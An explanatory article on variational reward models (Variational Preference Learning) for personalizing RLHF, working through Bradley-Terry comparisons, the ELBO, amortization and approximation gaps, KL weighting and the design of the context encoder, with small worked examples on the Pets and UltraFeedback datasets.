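# Inferring a user's preference type from a few comparisons with variational reward models

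## Comparisons, reward models and users who disagree

A variational reward model uses a handful of a person's past choices to predict what that person will prefer. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models, and sometimes robots, to human judgments. Standard RLHF produces one scoring function for everybody, while a variational reward model infers a short list of numbers from each user's choices and makes the score depend on that list. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach as Variational Preference Learning (VPL).

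### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual RLHF recipe. Developers collect human choices between two responses to the same prompt, fit a reward model to those choices, and then optimize the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model is normally a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the reward $r$.

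The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model connects rewards to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. A gap of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The rule also leaves room for slips and changes of mind: someone whose reward for A is 2.2 higher than for B still picks B one time in ten.

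To fit the rewards, developers minimize the log-loss, which for each labeled pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. At 0.5 it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and at 0.1 it is 2.303, so confident errors produce a large loss. Over many labels for the same pair, the loss is smallest when the model's probability for a response equals the share of people who chose it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. That is the right target if everyone has the same tastes and their choices differ only by noise.

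### One reward for two types of user

Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset, Pets, to show what happens when users disagree. They had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of four animals, and every comparison pairs sentences about two different animals. There are two simulated types of user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The types agree on five of the six possible pairings of animals and disagree only on dogs against cats, the divergent pair.

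Take equal numbers of each type and fit one reward function to their pooled labels. Write $d$ for the reward of dogs minus the reward of cats. Half the labels on this pair favor dogs and half favor cats, so the average loss there is

$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-d).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is zero only at $d = 0$. The best single model therefore gives dogs and cats the same reward, predicts 0.5, and has a loss of $\ln 2$ on every dog-cat label. More data or a bigger network will not help, because the user's type determines these labels and is not among the model's inputs.

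An average over all six pairings hides this. If the pairings are equally common, a single model that gets the five shared pairings right and guesses on the sixth scores 11 out of 12, about 92%. In Poddar and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the ordinary BTL model scored 94.92% on the full dataset and 63.27% on the dog-cat pairs alone, while VPL scored 100% on both. The BTL model beat a coin flip on the dog-cat pairs because one group in the data was larger than the other, and a model that always predicts the larger group's preference is right more than half the time.

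The prediction of 0.5 also fits two different populations equally well: one split into two camps with firm, opposing preferences, and one in which everyone is indifferent. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) observes that the standard procedure treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share, so fitting one BTL model amounts to assuming the second case. Pooled labels with the names removed cannot distinguish the two cases, but several answers from the same person can, since a member of a camp will keep giving the same answer.

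When the groups are unequal in size, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons favors one of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a BTL model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In Pets with equal groups, birds score 1, dogs and cats 0.5 each, and rabbits 0. If 60% of users prefer dogs to cats, the model ranks dogs above cats for everyone, however strongly the other 40% prefer cats.

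Their example with higher stakes is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may decide whether they can afford college. The pooled labels push the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it would bring more total benefit than leaving it out. They also proved that, when the relevant facts about the annotators are missing, no algorithm can in general recover average utility from comparisons, because a comparison records which option someone preferred but not by how much.

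It is less clear how much of this carries over from invented users to real ones. In MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of language-model responses, the two expert annotators on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Reward models also handle such pairs worse than the arithmetic above suggests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the models predicted similar reward gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A user may therefore get a confident prediction that reflects someone else's preference, when the prediction should be 0.5.

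Two people can disagree about a pair because it is a close call, and a per-user model doesn't help with that. It helps only when disagreement is stable within a person and carries over from one question to the next. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for such disagreement with a simple class of models, where a reward is a direction in a language model's internal representation. On synthetic users with planted, opposed tastes, one shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices and a user's own direction predicted 91%. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real raters, the per-user terms brought no reliable gain. They could have missed preferences that were weaker or that a linear direction cannot express. Still, Pets shows what a single reward cannot do but gives little evidence of how often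 the problem arises.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which models the extent of hidden disagreement by giving each option a distribution of rewards across people instead of a single score. In the simpler of their two versions, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each option. On Pets, a good fit would give dogs and cats the same mean and a large variance, which would usefully indicate that people differ about them. But it would still predict 0.5 for dogs against cats for every user, because the model has no information about the individual user.

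### Adding the user to the model

VPL adds the missing input. Each user has a vector $z$, the user latent ("latent" because nobody observes it), and the reward becomes a function of both the response and the vector:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A, z) - r(B, z)\big).$$

This is the BTL model again, with one reward function for each value of $z$. For Pets, a single coordinate would be enough, with dogs scoring above cats when it is positive and below when it is negative. Training may produce these meanings without anyone assigning them in advance, because a vector that separates the types makes the labels easier to predict.

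The model infers $z$ from context comparisons, which are a few labeled pairs from the user. It then predicts the user's choice in a target comparison, another pair from the same user. In one data point that Poddar and colleagues print, the user twice chooses a cat sentence over a dog sentence in the context, and the target compares cats with birds. The context identifies the user as a cat person, but this makes no difference for this target because both types of user choose birds. The method needs no demographic data or self-description. Its only requirement beyond those of ordinary RLHF is that the dataset record which labels came from the same person.

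Before the user answers any comparisons, the model has a prior, a probability distribution over $z$ that describes users in general. After the context comparisons, it should have a posterior, which is the distribution updated to account for the user's answers. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each $z$ by the probability that a user with that $z$ would have given those answers, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

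With two types the calculation fits on one line. Suppose dog people and cat people are equally common, and each gives the answer typical of their type 90% of the time, which in BTL terms is a reward gap of 2.2. A new user picks dogs over cats. The probability that this is a dog person becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

A second answer in favor of dogs raises the probability that the user is a dog person to $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 81/82$, or about 0.988. Each answer for dogs multiplies the odds of a dog person by nine and each answer for cats divides them by nine, so one of each returns the odds to their starting value. Both types answer a choice between birds and rabbits the same way, so even a hundred such answers would leave the odds unchanged.

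To predict the next dog-cat choice, the model averages the two types' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. The table shows this average and the expected log-loss on that choice.

| Answers so far | Probability of a dog person | Probability of choosing dogs next | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Dogs | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.471 |
| Dogs, dogs | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.346 |
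| Dogs, cats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Type known for certain | 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

Two consistent answers remove nearly all the loss that comes from not knowing the user's type. The remaining 0.325 comes from the user's own inconsistency, which more context cannot remove. In Pets, however, the simulated users always answer according to their type, and the contexts consist entirely of dog-cat pairs, so a single answer identifies the type. The dataset is therefore an easy test of whether a model can use the latent at all.

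### Distributions over z, and one encoder for everyone

Real preferences will not sort into two known types, so VPL makes $z$ a vector of continuous numbers and represents uncertainty about $z$ with a Gaussian distribution. For a single number, this is a bell curve whose mean is its center and whose variance measures its spread. For a vector, VPL uses one mean and one variance per coordinate. A user who has answered several revealing questions should get a narrow distribution, and one who has answered only questions about birds and rabbits should get one close to the prior. The prior is usually the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate (Kim and Kim, 2026, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

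Exact updating with Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible $z$. The sum has two terms for dog and cat people, but it becomes an integral over a high-dimensional space when $z$ is continuous, and that integral has no formula when a neural network computes the rewards. Variational inference instead searches a manageable family of distributions, here the Gaussians, for the member closest to the true posterior.

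"Closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ is the average, over values drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of $q$'s probability divided by $p$'s:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also measures how far answers have moved a belief. One dog answer takes the two-type belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), a divergence from the prior of 0.368. Two agreeing answers bring it to 0.627, and certainty would bring it to $\ln 2$, the maximum for two types that start out equally likely. Swapping the arguments changes the value, which becomes 0.511 in the one-answer case.

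*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) compares, in general form, two ways to carry out the search. The classical way fits a separate distribution for each latent variable. For preferences, that means using each user's answers to adjust that user's means and variances step by step until the fit stops improving, then repeating the process for each new user. The amortized way trains one function that maps observations to the parameters of the distribution. In VPL this function is the encoder, a network that takes in the context comparisons and outputs the means and variances for $z$. Poddar and colleagues train it together with the reward model on an objective called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and the method is called "amortized" because that computation is spread over all later users. Inferring a new user's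 distribution then takes a single pass through the network.

Amortized inference can be less accurate than fitting each user separately. A separate fit can choose any Gaussian for each user, while an encoder can produce only what its one set of weights allows. The encoder therefore never comes closer to the posterior than the best separate fits, and any shortfall is called the amortization gap. Margossian and Blei proved that a function with no gap exists when each latent variable accounts only for its own observations, given the parameters that all the observations share. Preference data has this form if users answer independently of one another, since a user's labels depend on that user's $z$ and on a reward model common to everyone. Two users who gave the same answers to the same questions should then get the same distribution, as they do from an encoder. The encoder still has to be flexible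 enough to represent the function, and training has to find it.

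## The training objective and what it approximates

VPL trains the encoder and the reward model to make each user's labels more probable. It can't train the encoder against correct values of $z$ because no dataset records them.

### The probability of one user's labels

Suppose a user has labeled $N$ pairs. Write $D$ for the set of labels, $w_i$ for the option the user chose in pair $i$, and $l_i$ for the option the user rejected. For a given $z$, the BTL model gives the whole set the probability

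$$p(D \mid z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r(w_i, z) - r(l_i, z)\big).$$

Since $z$ is unknown, the probability of the labels is the average of this product over the prior:

$$p(D) = \int p(z)\, p(D \mid z)\, dz.$$

Statisticians call $p(D)$ the evidence. Training should raise its logarithm, summed over users.

All of a user's labels share one $z$, so the dataset must group labels by annotator. In the earlier example, half the users are dog people and half are cat people, and each gives their type's answer 90% of the time. The probability that one person chooses dogs twice is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. For two people picked at random, the probability that both choose dogs is 0.25. Two dog-cat answers therefore match 82% of the time when they come from the same person and 50% of the time when they come from two random people, and training can discover the types only from this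 difference. Shuffling the labels among annotators would remove the difference, and the best model would then ignore $z$.

Forming the groups requires only an arbitrary ID number for each annotator, which Poddar and colleagues point out is easy to obtain when annotators label in batches. Each annotator must label several pairs, because the model can't learn how a person's choices agree from a single label.

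### A lower bound on the evidence

The integral is too expensive to compute. In Poddar and colleagues' language experiments $z$ has 512 or 1,024 coordinates, and each value of $z$ requires its own run of the reward model on every pair. Variational inference uses the encoder's distribution, $q(z \mid D)$, to avoid the integral. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing, but it turns the integral into an average over $q$:

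$$\ln p(D) = \ln \int q(z \mid D)\, \frac{p(D \mid z)\, p(z)}{q(z \mid D)}\, dz = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(D \mid z)\, p(z)}{q(z \mid D)}\right].$$

The next step is Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downward. For example, the average of 0.81 and 0.01 is 0.41, whose logarithm is −0.89, while the average of their logarithms is −2.41. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, and the fraction splits into two terms:

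$$\ln p(D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ELBO. Its first term measures how well values of $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution explain the labels. The second subtracts the KL divergence from that distribution to the prior. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) shows that the left-hand side exceeds the ELBO by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z \mid D))$, the divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior given by Bayes' rule. For a fixed reward model, raising the ELBO therefore brings the encoder's distribution closer to that posterior, even though training never computes it.

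The two-type example shows the trade-off. A user has chosen dogs over cats twice, and each row of the table evaluates a different belief about that user.

| Belief that the user is a dog person | Expected log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | −2.408 | 0 | −2.408 |
| 0.9 | −0.650 | 0.368 | −1.018 |
| 0.988 (Bayes' rule) | −0.264 | 0.627 | −0.892 |
| 1 | −0.211 | 0.693 | −0.904 |

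The posterior from Bayes' rule gives the highest ELBO, $\ln 0.41$, which equals the log probability of the labels, so the bound is exact at that posterior. Putting all the probability on one type fits the labels slightly better but makes the KL term larger. It would give the higher objective if the KL term were removed.

### One training step

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term has a formula. A coordinate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes

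$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right),$$

which is zero at $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and about 0.82 at $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$. The expected log-likelihood has no formula, so the model estimates it from a random draw of $z$.

Training the encoder by gradient descent requires computing how the loss would change if the encoder's outputs changed slightly, which is not possible if $z$ is drawn directly from a random number generator. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the encoder, and then computing $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. With $\mu = 0.4$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = -1.2$, the sample is $z = -0.2$. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 lowers $z$ by 0.012, so gradients can flow from the labels through the reward model and $z$ to the encoder.

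Poddar and colleagues' Algorithm 1 puts these pieces together and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a batch of labeled pairs.
2. Run the encoder on the batch to get a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of $z$.
3. Draw one $z$ from that Gaussian.
4. Append $z$ to both options in every pair and compute their rewards.
5. Compute the log-loss of the labels under the BTL model.
6. Add the KL divergence from the prior, multiplied by the KL weight $\beta$.
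7. Update the encoder and the reward model to reduce the total.

Each batch must come from one annotator, because the objective first samples a user and then a set of that user's labels. The listing implements this objective but omits the requirement. A batch that mixed annotators would produce one $z$ for people with different tastes.

The random draw can be dropped after training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) compares its own method with a reimplementation of VPL that sets the variance to zero at evaluation, so the same context always gives the same rewards. The drawback is that the prediction no longer averages over the types a user might still belong to.

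### Labels that the encoder has not read

In Algorithm 1, the encoder reads the same labels that the reward model must predict. The latent can therefore produce good predictions in training by storing those labels, without representing the preferences behind them. Stored labels do not help predict a new user's choices on comparisons outside the context.

Their language experiments remove this shortcut by pairing each target comparison with context comparisons sampled from a pool of the same user's labels. They also repeat each target four or eight times with different contexts, which they found essential on larger datasets. The main test data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores language-model responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Their UF-P-2 version has one simulated user who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always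 prefers the more honest response. UF-P-4 has one simulated user for each of the four attributes.

The split between context and target goes back to Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, who wanted a network to infer a whole function from a few of its points, for instance an image from a few pixels. They first derived the ELBO for a single set of points, as above. They then split the points into a context $C$ and targets $T$, because this better matches the use of the model at test time, and arrived at

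$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C, T)}\big[\ln p(T \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C, T) \,\|\, q(z \mid C)\big).$$

During training, the encoder runs once on all the data and once on the context alone, and the context-only output replaces the fixed prior. In principle, the exact posterior given the context should be used instead, but it is intractable, so the encoder approximates it. *Multi-Task Neural Processes* (2021) explains the KL term as keeping the summary of the context close to the summary of the targets, since both come from the same source.

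Support for this objective comes more from experiments than from theory. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) calls the choice largely empirical, and *Learning multi-modal generative models with permutation-invariant encoders and tighter variational objectives* (2023) notes that the objective can perform worse than a biased estimate of the targets' log-likelihood. *DnNP* (November 2026) still trains with a neural-process ELBO, using a context-target split for every task and a single reparameterized sample.

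In VPL's simpler language version, the encoder takes only the context as input, even in training, and the KL term still compares its output with a fixed prior. With $\beta = 1$ the objective is still a lower bound, but on the log-probability of the target label for a user about whom the model has no information. The distribution that maximizes this bound is not the posterior given the context. For the user with one dog answer, with the reward model held fixed, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.90 that this is a dog person, while the maximizing distribution gives 0.80. Even a context that identified the user's type with certainty would raise the second figure only to 0.85, because the objective subtracts the full KL divergence from the expected log-probability of a single target label. A smaller KL weight, or several targets per context, would let the distribution move further from the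 prior.

### Wrong shape, imperfect encoder, too little data

Even with a sound objective, the encoder's distribution can describe a user poorly, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose $z$ has one coordinate with a standard Gaussian prior, and the reward model scores dogs 2.2 above cats when $z$ is positive and 2.2 below when it is negative. After the user chooses dogs over cats once, the true posterior has 90% of its probability above zero and a sudden step at zero that no Gaussian can match. The best Gaussian approximation has mean 0.73 and standard deviation 0.69, with 86% of its probability above zero. Its ELBO is 0.11 nats (natural-log units) below $\ln p(D)$. Cremer and colleagues call this shortfall the approximation gap.

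Now suppose the encoder is poorly trained and outputs the prior for this user. The ELBO drops by a further 0.40 nats. This loss is the amortization gap, because fitting a Gaussian to this user separately would have avoided it. The two gaps add up to 0.51 nats, the full divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior.

Closing both gaps would still leave a one-in-ten chance that the user is a cat person. That uncertainty comes from having only one answer from the user, so a better network cannot reduce it.

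Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, the networks on which VPL's design is based, which compress an image into a latent vector and then reconstruct it. For each of up to 1,000 training images, they optimized a separate Gaussian until its ELBO stopped improving and compared the result with the encoder's output. The approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap 1.34 on handwritten digits, 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on simplified color photographs. The encoder's errors therefore mattered more as the data became harder. A larger encoder cut the amortization gap on clothing to 3.09. A more flexible family of distributions reduced the approximation gap on photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap rose to 42.12.

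These gap sizes will not carry over to preferences. Guessing eight binary labels by coin flip gives a total loss of only 5.5 nats, so a gap of 37 nats would be implausibly large. Anyone with a trained preference model could repeat the measurement by fitting a separate Gaussian to each of a few hundred users and comparing the ELBOs.

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives a remedy for each gap. Normalizing flows, which pass a Gaussian sample through a series of invertible functions, reduce the approximation gap by allowing more complicated distributions. Kim and Kim use a flow in SPL. The amortization gap can be reduced by starting from the encoder's output and optimizing for a few steps on the individual case. In a preference model, this would require some fitting for every new user, which amortization was supposed to avoid.

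*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive encoder can hurt generalization, and that restricting it can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. Such an encoder could fit the preferences of its training users closely and those of new users poorly. UF-P-2 is a weak test for this because every "new" user belongs to one of two types that each labeled about 4,000 pairs, whereas real annotators are all different and label far fewer.

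### Which prior, and whose codes

Poddar and colleagues start with the usual standard Gaussian prior. In their control tasks, where a simulated robot must act on a user's preferences, they let training adjust the prior's mean and variance, which they report improves performance and stability.

Learning the Gaussian prior probably helps by making optimization easier. It does not let the model represent new kinds of population, because the first layer of the reward network can already undo any shift or rescaling of $z$. Whether learned or standard, the prior has a single peak, whereas dog people and cat people form two clusters. The reward model therefore has to create the clusters, for example by changing abruptly at $z = 0$, which produces lopsided posteriors that a Gaussian encoder fits badly.

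*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete codes, which seem a natural way to represent types of user, but it assigns them to prompts and examples rather than to people. The model has a table of learned vectors, each meant to represent a factor such as safety or correctness. A posterior network takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and outputs a weight for each code. A prior network predicts these weights from the prompt alone, and a KL term with a weight of 0.05 keeps the two sets of weights close. During training, the model gradually shifts from the posterior's weights to the prior's, because only the prompt will be available when it generates text. Among tables of 8 to 256 codes, those with 32 to 64 codes were the most accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred.

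Gong and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels and added a marker to the prompts of the reversed examples. With the markers, the model beat ordinary preference training at every share they tried, and by a wider margin than usual when half the labels were reversed. It could separate two opposed standards because the prompt showed which one applied. In Pets, though, every user sees the same prompt, so the prior network would output the same weights for dog people and cat people, and the prediction would again be 0.5. They leave differences between populations to future work.

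A discrete prior over users would eliminate the approximation gap. With 64 types, for example, the integral becomes a sum of 64 terms, and Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. This requires scoring each context comparison under all 64 types, and the model would have to describe everyone with those types.

### The weight on the KL term

In the derivation, the KL term has a weight of 1 when the loss sums over the labels the encoder has read. Kim and Kim's version averages over the user's labels instead, so the matching weight is $1/N$ for $N$ labels. With eight labels, a weight of 1 on the averaged loss would make the KL term eight times too large.

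Developers treat the weight as a setting to tune. In the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1 on a repeating cosine schedule, with a new cycle every quarter of training. While the weight is low, the two networks can learn to pass information through $z$. As the weight rises, the KL term pulls the distributions back toward the prior. Such schedules are a common way to guard against posterior collapse, in which the reward model makes no use of the latent. For language, they used a constant weight of 0.0001 on Pets and 0.0 on the UltraFeedback datasets. At 0.0001, the KL term has little effect. If each of 512 coordinates diverged from the prior by 1 nat, the loss would rise by only 0.05, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a 50/50 guess on one label.

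A weight below 1 has an exact interpretation when the encoder reads the labels it is scored on. For a fixed reward model and an unrestricted family of distributions, the best choice is

$$q(z \mid D) \propto p(z)\, p(D \mid z)^{1/\beta},$$

which is Bayes' rule with every answer counted $1/\beta$ times. One dog answer should give odds of 9 to 1 that the user is a dog person. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds become 81 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.0001$ the model treats one answer as 10,000 identical ones.

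Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) proved a result of the same form for a different latent variable in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their $z$ is the probability that one particular response beats another, inferred from example comparisons, rather than a description of a user. With a uniform prior, the optimal distribution after one observed choice has a mean of 0.67 at a KL weight of 1 and 0.92 at a weight of 0.1, and it becomes more concentrated as the weight approaches zero.

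One experiment tested the effect of removing the KL term by reversing some of the example comparisons and checking whether the model followed the reversed preference in the same proportion. With 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 with a constant weight on it, and 0.10 with a weight that fell as the number of examples grew. A similar model trained on the plain BTL loss scored 0.26, so the variational method brought almost no benefit without the KL term.

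Zero weight is still a legitimate choice for a model that only has to predict. When the target label is outside the context $C$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C)}\big[\ln p(y \mid z)\big] \;\le\; \ln \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C)}\big[p(y \mid z)\big],$$

where $y$ is the target label. The right-hand side is the log-probability of that label after averaging over the encoder's distribution, so training raises a lower bound on the quantity that matters for prediction. VPL's results on UltraFeedback come from this objective. They are evidence about an encoder trained to predict, and they don't test whether its distributions resemble Bayesian posteriors.

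When the KL term has zero weight, the encoder's variance loses its meaning. An average over $q$ cannot exceed the value at the best single $z$, so training pushes the variance toward zero in every direction that affects the rewards. In directions that the reward model ignores, nothing determines the variance. For example, a user who has compared only birds with rabbits should get a wide distribution under the full ELBO, covering both dog people and cat people. Without the KL term, the encoder can instead output a narrow distribution around a $z$ that scores dogs and cats equally. Both distributions correctly predict 0.5 for dogs against cats, but the narrow one describes a user known to be indifferent, even though this user has never compared the two.

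The KL term also limits what $z$ contains. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a model that infers a user vector from a few interactions and adapts a language model's weights to it. Averaged over users, the KL term equals the information that $z$ carries about the context plus the divergence between the overall distribution of users' latents and the prior. The first part discourages the encoder from storing incidental details, such as the topics of the user's questions. The second keeps the overall distribution close to the prior. If the KL term has zero weight, both restraints disappear, and a $z$ drawn from the prior, which VPL uses to train its policies in the control tasks, might not resemble any user's.

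## How the encoder turns answers into a latent

The encoder reduces a handful of comparisons between texts to a mean and a variance for each coordinate of $z$. Poddar and colleagues built one encoder for language and a simpler one for their control tasks. The difference between them explains a later disagreement about how many answers VPL can accept.

### One context, step by step

Take a user in UF-P-2 who has answered eight comparisons, and the version of VPL built on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. The encoder works in four steps:

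1. The language model processes each prompt together with one of its two responses, which makes 16 texts. From each text the encoder keeps only the model's internal state at the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers called an embedding.
2. A two-layer network, the pair encoder, takes the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response and outputs one vector for the comparison. The same network handles all eight comparisons.
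3. A self-attention layer combines the eight vectors.
4. Linear layers convert the result into the mean and variance of $z$, with 1,024 numbers each.

The GPT-2 version works the same way, but its latent has 512 coordinates. In the Llama version, 65,536 numbers go into step 2 and 2,048 come out of step 4.

The last token is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so only its state can depend on the whole prompt and response. Poddar and colleagues also tried a weighted average over tokens and a dedicated text-embedding method, but the last token worked best.

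In step 2, the pair encoder always receives the embedding of the chosen response first. This order indicates the user's answer without a separate label, so reversing an answer means swapping the two embeddings.

Self-attention lets the comparisons influence one another. For each comparison $i$, the layer computes a weighted average over the whole context,

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

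where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned linear transformations of the pair vectors and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. Training can therefore give more weight to revealing comparisons. This is useful in UF-P-4, where some context questions get the same answer from two or three of the four user types.

Poddar and colleagues compute the context embeddings once, before training, and freeze them. Each training example contains eight context comparisons, or 16 texts, and two target responses, so without this step the language model would do eight times as much work on the context as on the target. The Llama experiments draw contexts from a pool of 16 comparisons, so only 32 texts need embedding. Feeding the model the raw text of all eight comparisons at once would make the input very long.

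Training cannot adjust a frozen embedding, so if the last-token vector omits a detail that matters to users, such as whether a response admits uncertainty, the encoder cannot recover it.

### Any order, any number

Bayes' rule shows how the encoder should treat a set of answers. The logarithm of the posterior is

$$\ln p(z \mid D) = \ln p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(w_i, z) - r(l_i, z)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

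Each answer contributes one term to a sum, which can include any number of answers and doesn't depend on their order. A good encoder should have both properties.

*Deep Sets*, a 2017 paper by Zaheer and colleagues, gives a standard design that guarantees them. One network $\phi$ processes each item separately, the results are added, and a second network $\rho$ processes the total:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

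VPL's language encoder has nearly this form, with the pair encoder as $\phi$, the final linear layers as $\rho$, and self-attention in place of the plain sum. Self-attention ignores order unless designers add positional embeddings, which mark each item's place in the sequence. Group Preference Optimization, a related method that predicts preferences from a few examples, leaves them out so that order has no effect, according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Poddar and colleagues treat the context as a set and mention no positional embeddings.

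Attention produces one vector per comparison, so the encoder still has to merge them. It usually averages them, which keeps the result independent of order but loses the number of answers. If all eight pair vectors were identical, every attention weight would be 1/8 and the output would be the same as for a single comparison. Under Bayes' rule, however, repeated answers strengthen the evidence. In the earlier two-type example, one answer for dogs gives a probability of 0.9 that the user is a dog person, and two give 0.988.

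Real comparisons contain different texts, and their incidental content tends to cancel out in the average as more comparisons are added, so the average may roughly indicate how many there are. Adding the vectors instead, or supplying $N$ as an extra input, would provide the number directly.

### Does VPL need a fixed number of answers?

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) state that VPL can infer a new user's latent only from a fixed number of answers. They attribute this restriction to the encoder's first layer, which is linear and expects an input of fixed length. In their experiments on simulated driving and robot tasks, they had to train a new VPL model for each number of answers they compared.

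This matches Poddar and colleagues' control tasks, where the encoder is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a latent of 8, 16 or 32 coordinates. In their robot-arm task, a state is seven numbers. If the network takes two states and a label for each comparison, two comparisons make 30 inputs and sixteen make 240. The first layer then needs 7,680 weights for two comparisons and 61,440 for sixteen, so a network built for one size cannot accept the other. Padding short contexts with blanks would get around this if training included padded examples.

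Such an encoder is also sensitive to the order of the comparisons, because it applies different weights to each position in the list. Eight comparisons can be arranged in 40,320 ways, and the network has to learn, from examples, that all of these arrangements describe the same user.

The language version has neither restriction. Its pair encoder handles one comparison at a time, and attention accepts any number of vectors. Poddar and colleagues trained it on contexts of different sizes, with a random number of comparisons from two to eight in UF-P-4, and one to four in Pets. The limit that Kalra and colleagues describe therefore applies to the version they tested, but not to VPL in general. Their finding that VPL does poorly even with large contexts also concerns the fixed-size encoder, and they did not try an attention encoder on the same tasks.

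Handling a variable number of comparisons matters in practice because people differ in how much feedback they give. In the *SynthesizeMe!* benchmark of real raters, the median user supplied 7 comparisons in the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and 22 in the data from PRISM.

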